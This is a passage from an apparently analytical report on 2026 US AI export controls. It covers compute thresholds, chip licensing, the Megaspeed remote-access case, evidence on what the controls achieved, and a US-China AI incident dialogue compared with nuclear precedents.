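| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | More than 10 years |
| A project the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort | About 6 months |

The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a leading model at one foreign site, but it still allows research and serving a modest number of customers. It applies to each data centre, or to several linked closely enough to work as one, so a developer could still stay below it by dividing its work among unconnected operators.

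The threshold will also go out of date. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, and it had to keep raising the limit because ordinary machines caught up. For civilian buyers, the limit rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. Sellers will again want a higher limit as chips get faster, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. If those methods improve threefold a year, in three years 760 H100s will be able to do what about 20,000 can do now.

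A second part of the rule extends the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these five countries would send the chips elsewhere. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies covered by the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

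The same rule that extended chip controls also formally removed a standing export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had added that control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The formal removal came five months after the government had used export law to shut down two models.

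### Megaspeed

American policymakers suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping Chinese companies get restricted Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports the suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, Nvidia chip sales to China connected with the case exceeded $7 billion.

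The two figures probably measure different things, and neither shows how many chips crossed the border. At the chip prices given earlier, $7 billion would buy between 280,000 and 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, counting by owner, attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers at the end of 2025. If the reports are right, one intermediary could have added substantially to China's computing power.

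Smuggling and remote access call for different remedies. A location check on each chip would detect hardware that had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not a customer in Shenzhen remotely using a chip that stayed in Singapore. Detecting that requires knowing who the customer is. Before November, it was also much less clear that such an arrangement was illegal. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains significant but contestable claims about the legality of earlier deals.

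The case also shows that enforcement can come long after a sale. The chips were already in use when the rule came out, and Chinese companies may keep whatever models they trained on them. Similarly, Khan's nuclear smuggling network operated for well over a decade before governments broke it up in 2004.

### What the two kinds of control achieved

| Measure | What it restricted | Speed | Known results by December 2026 |
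|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Use of two hosted models | Same day | 19 days without Fable 5; a stricter filter |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Early use of a hosted model | At release | Vetted organisations got it first |
| Earlier chip controls | Sales of chips to China | Years | Less computing power for Chinese developers; widespread evasion |
| November rule | Renting and resale abroad | 90 days for existing services | Too early to measure |

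Controls on models took effect quickly, and companies obeyed them. The controls would have been most valuable if the restricted models had given attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Mythos 5 may have done so, since Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Limiting such a model to approved defenders gives them time to use it before others catch up. The evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers new capabilities is much weaker.

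Controls on chips have a longer record, and experts interpret it differently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but stresses that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models. An article in Just Security finds that restrictions on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, but export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. A Lawfare article similarly calls it a fallacy that denying rivals the best models keeps the United States ahead.

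These criticisms are persuasive if the purpose of export controls is a long lead in capability, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. They matter less if the purpose is to limit how much AI a rival can run, and Moonshot's shortage of chips in July suggests that such limits are real. However, American companies spend far more on chips, so they would have had a large advantage in computing power even without the controls.

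The November rule should act faster than a ban on sales, because cutting off a rented cluster takes effect immediately. If existing services stop in February 2027 for lack of a licence and developers do not find other chips, Grunewald's estimates imply that the effect on Chinese models could appear between August 2027 and August 2028.

American policy also changed direction too often in 2026 for anyone to isolate the effect of one measure. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get approval to sell some advanced chips to China, and in November the government tightened the rules for chips elsewhere. The first year of nuclear controls, with a failed plan at the United Nations and a Soviet programme that nobody could inspect, was a poor guide to how those controls later performed. One year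 of AI policy is no better a guide to how chip controls will perform over ten years.

### The US-China dialogue

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The next exchange was due by November. At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

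A channel of this kind lets governments warn each other but gives them no way to verify anything. The nearest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within two months of that agreement, but they had been negotiating about tests for years and could detect most of the banned explosions from outside each other's territory. Washington and Beijing have no comparable way to detect a training run.

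The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". That position rules out anything like the Baruch Plan, but it would still allow an agreement between two countries, each with its own inspectors and neither subject to an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their missiles this way.
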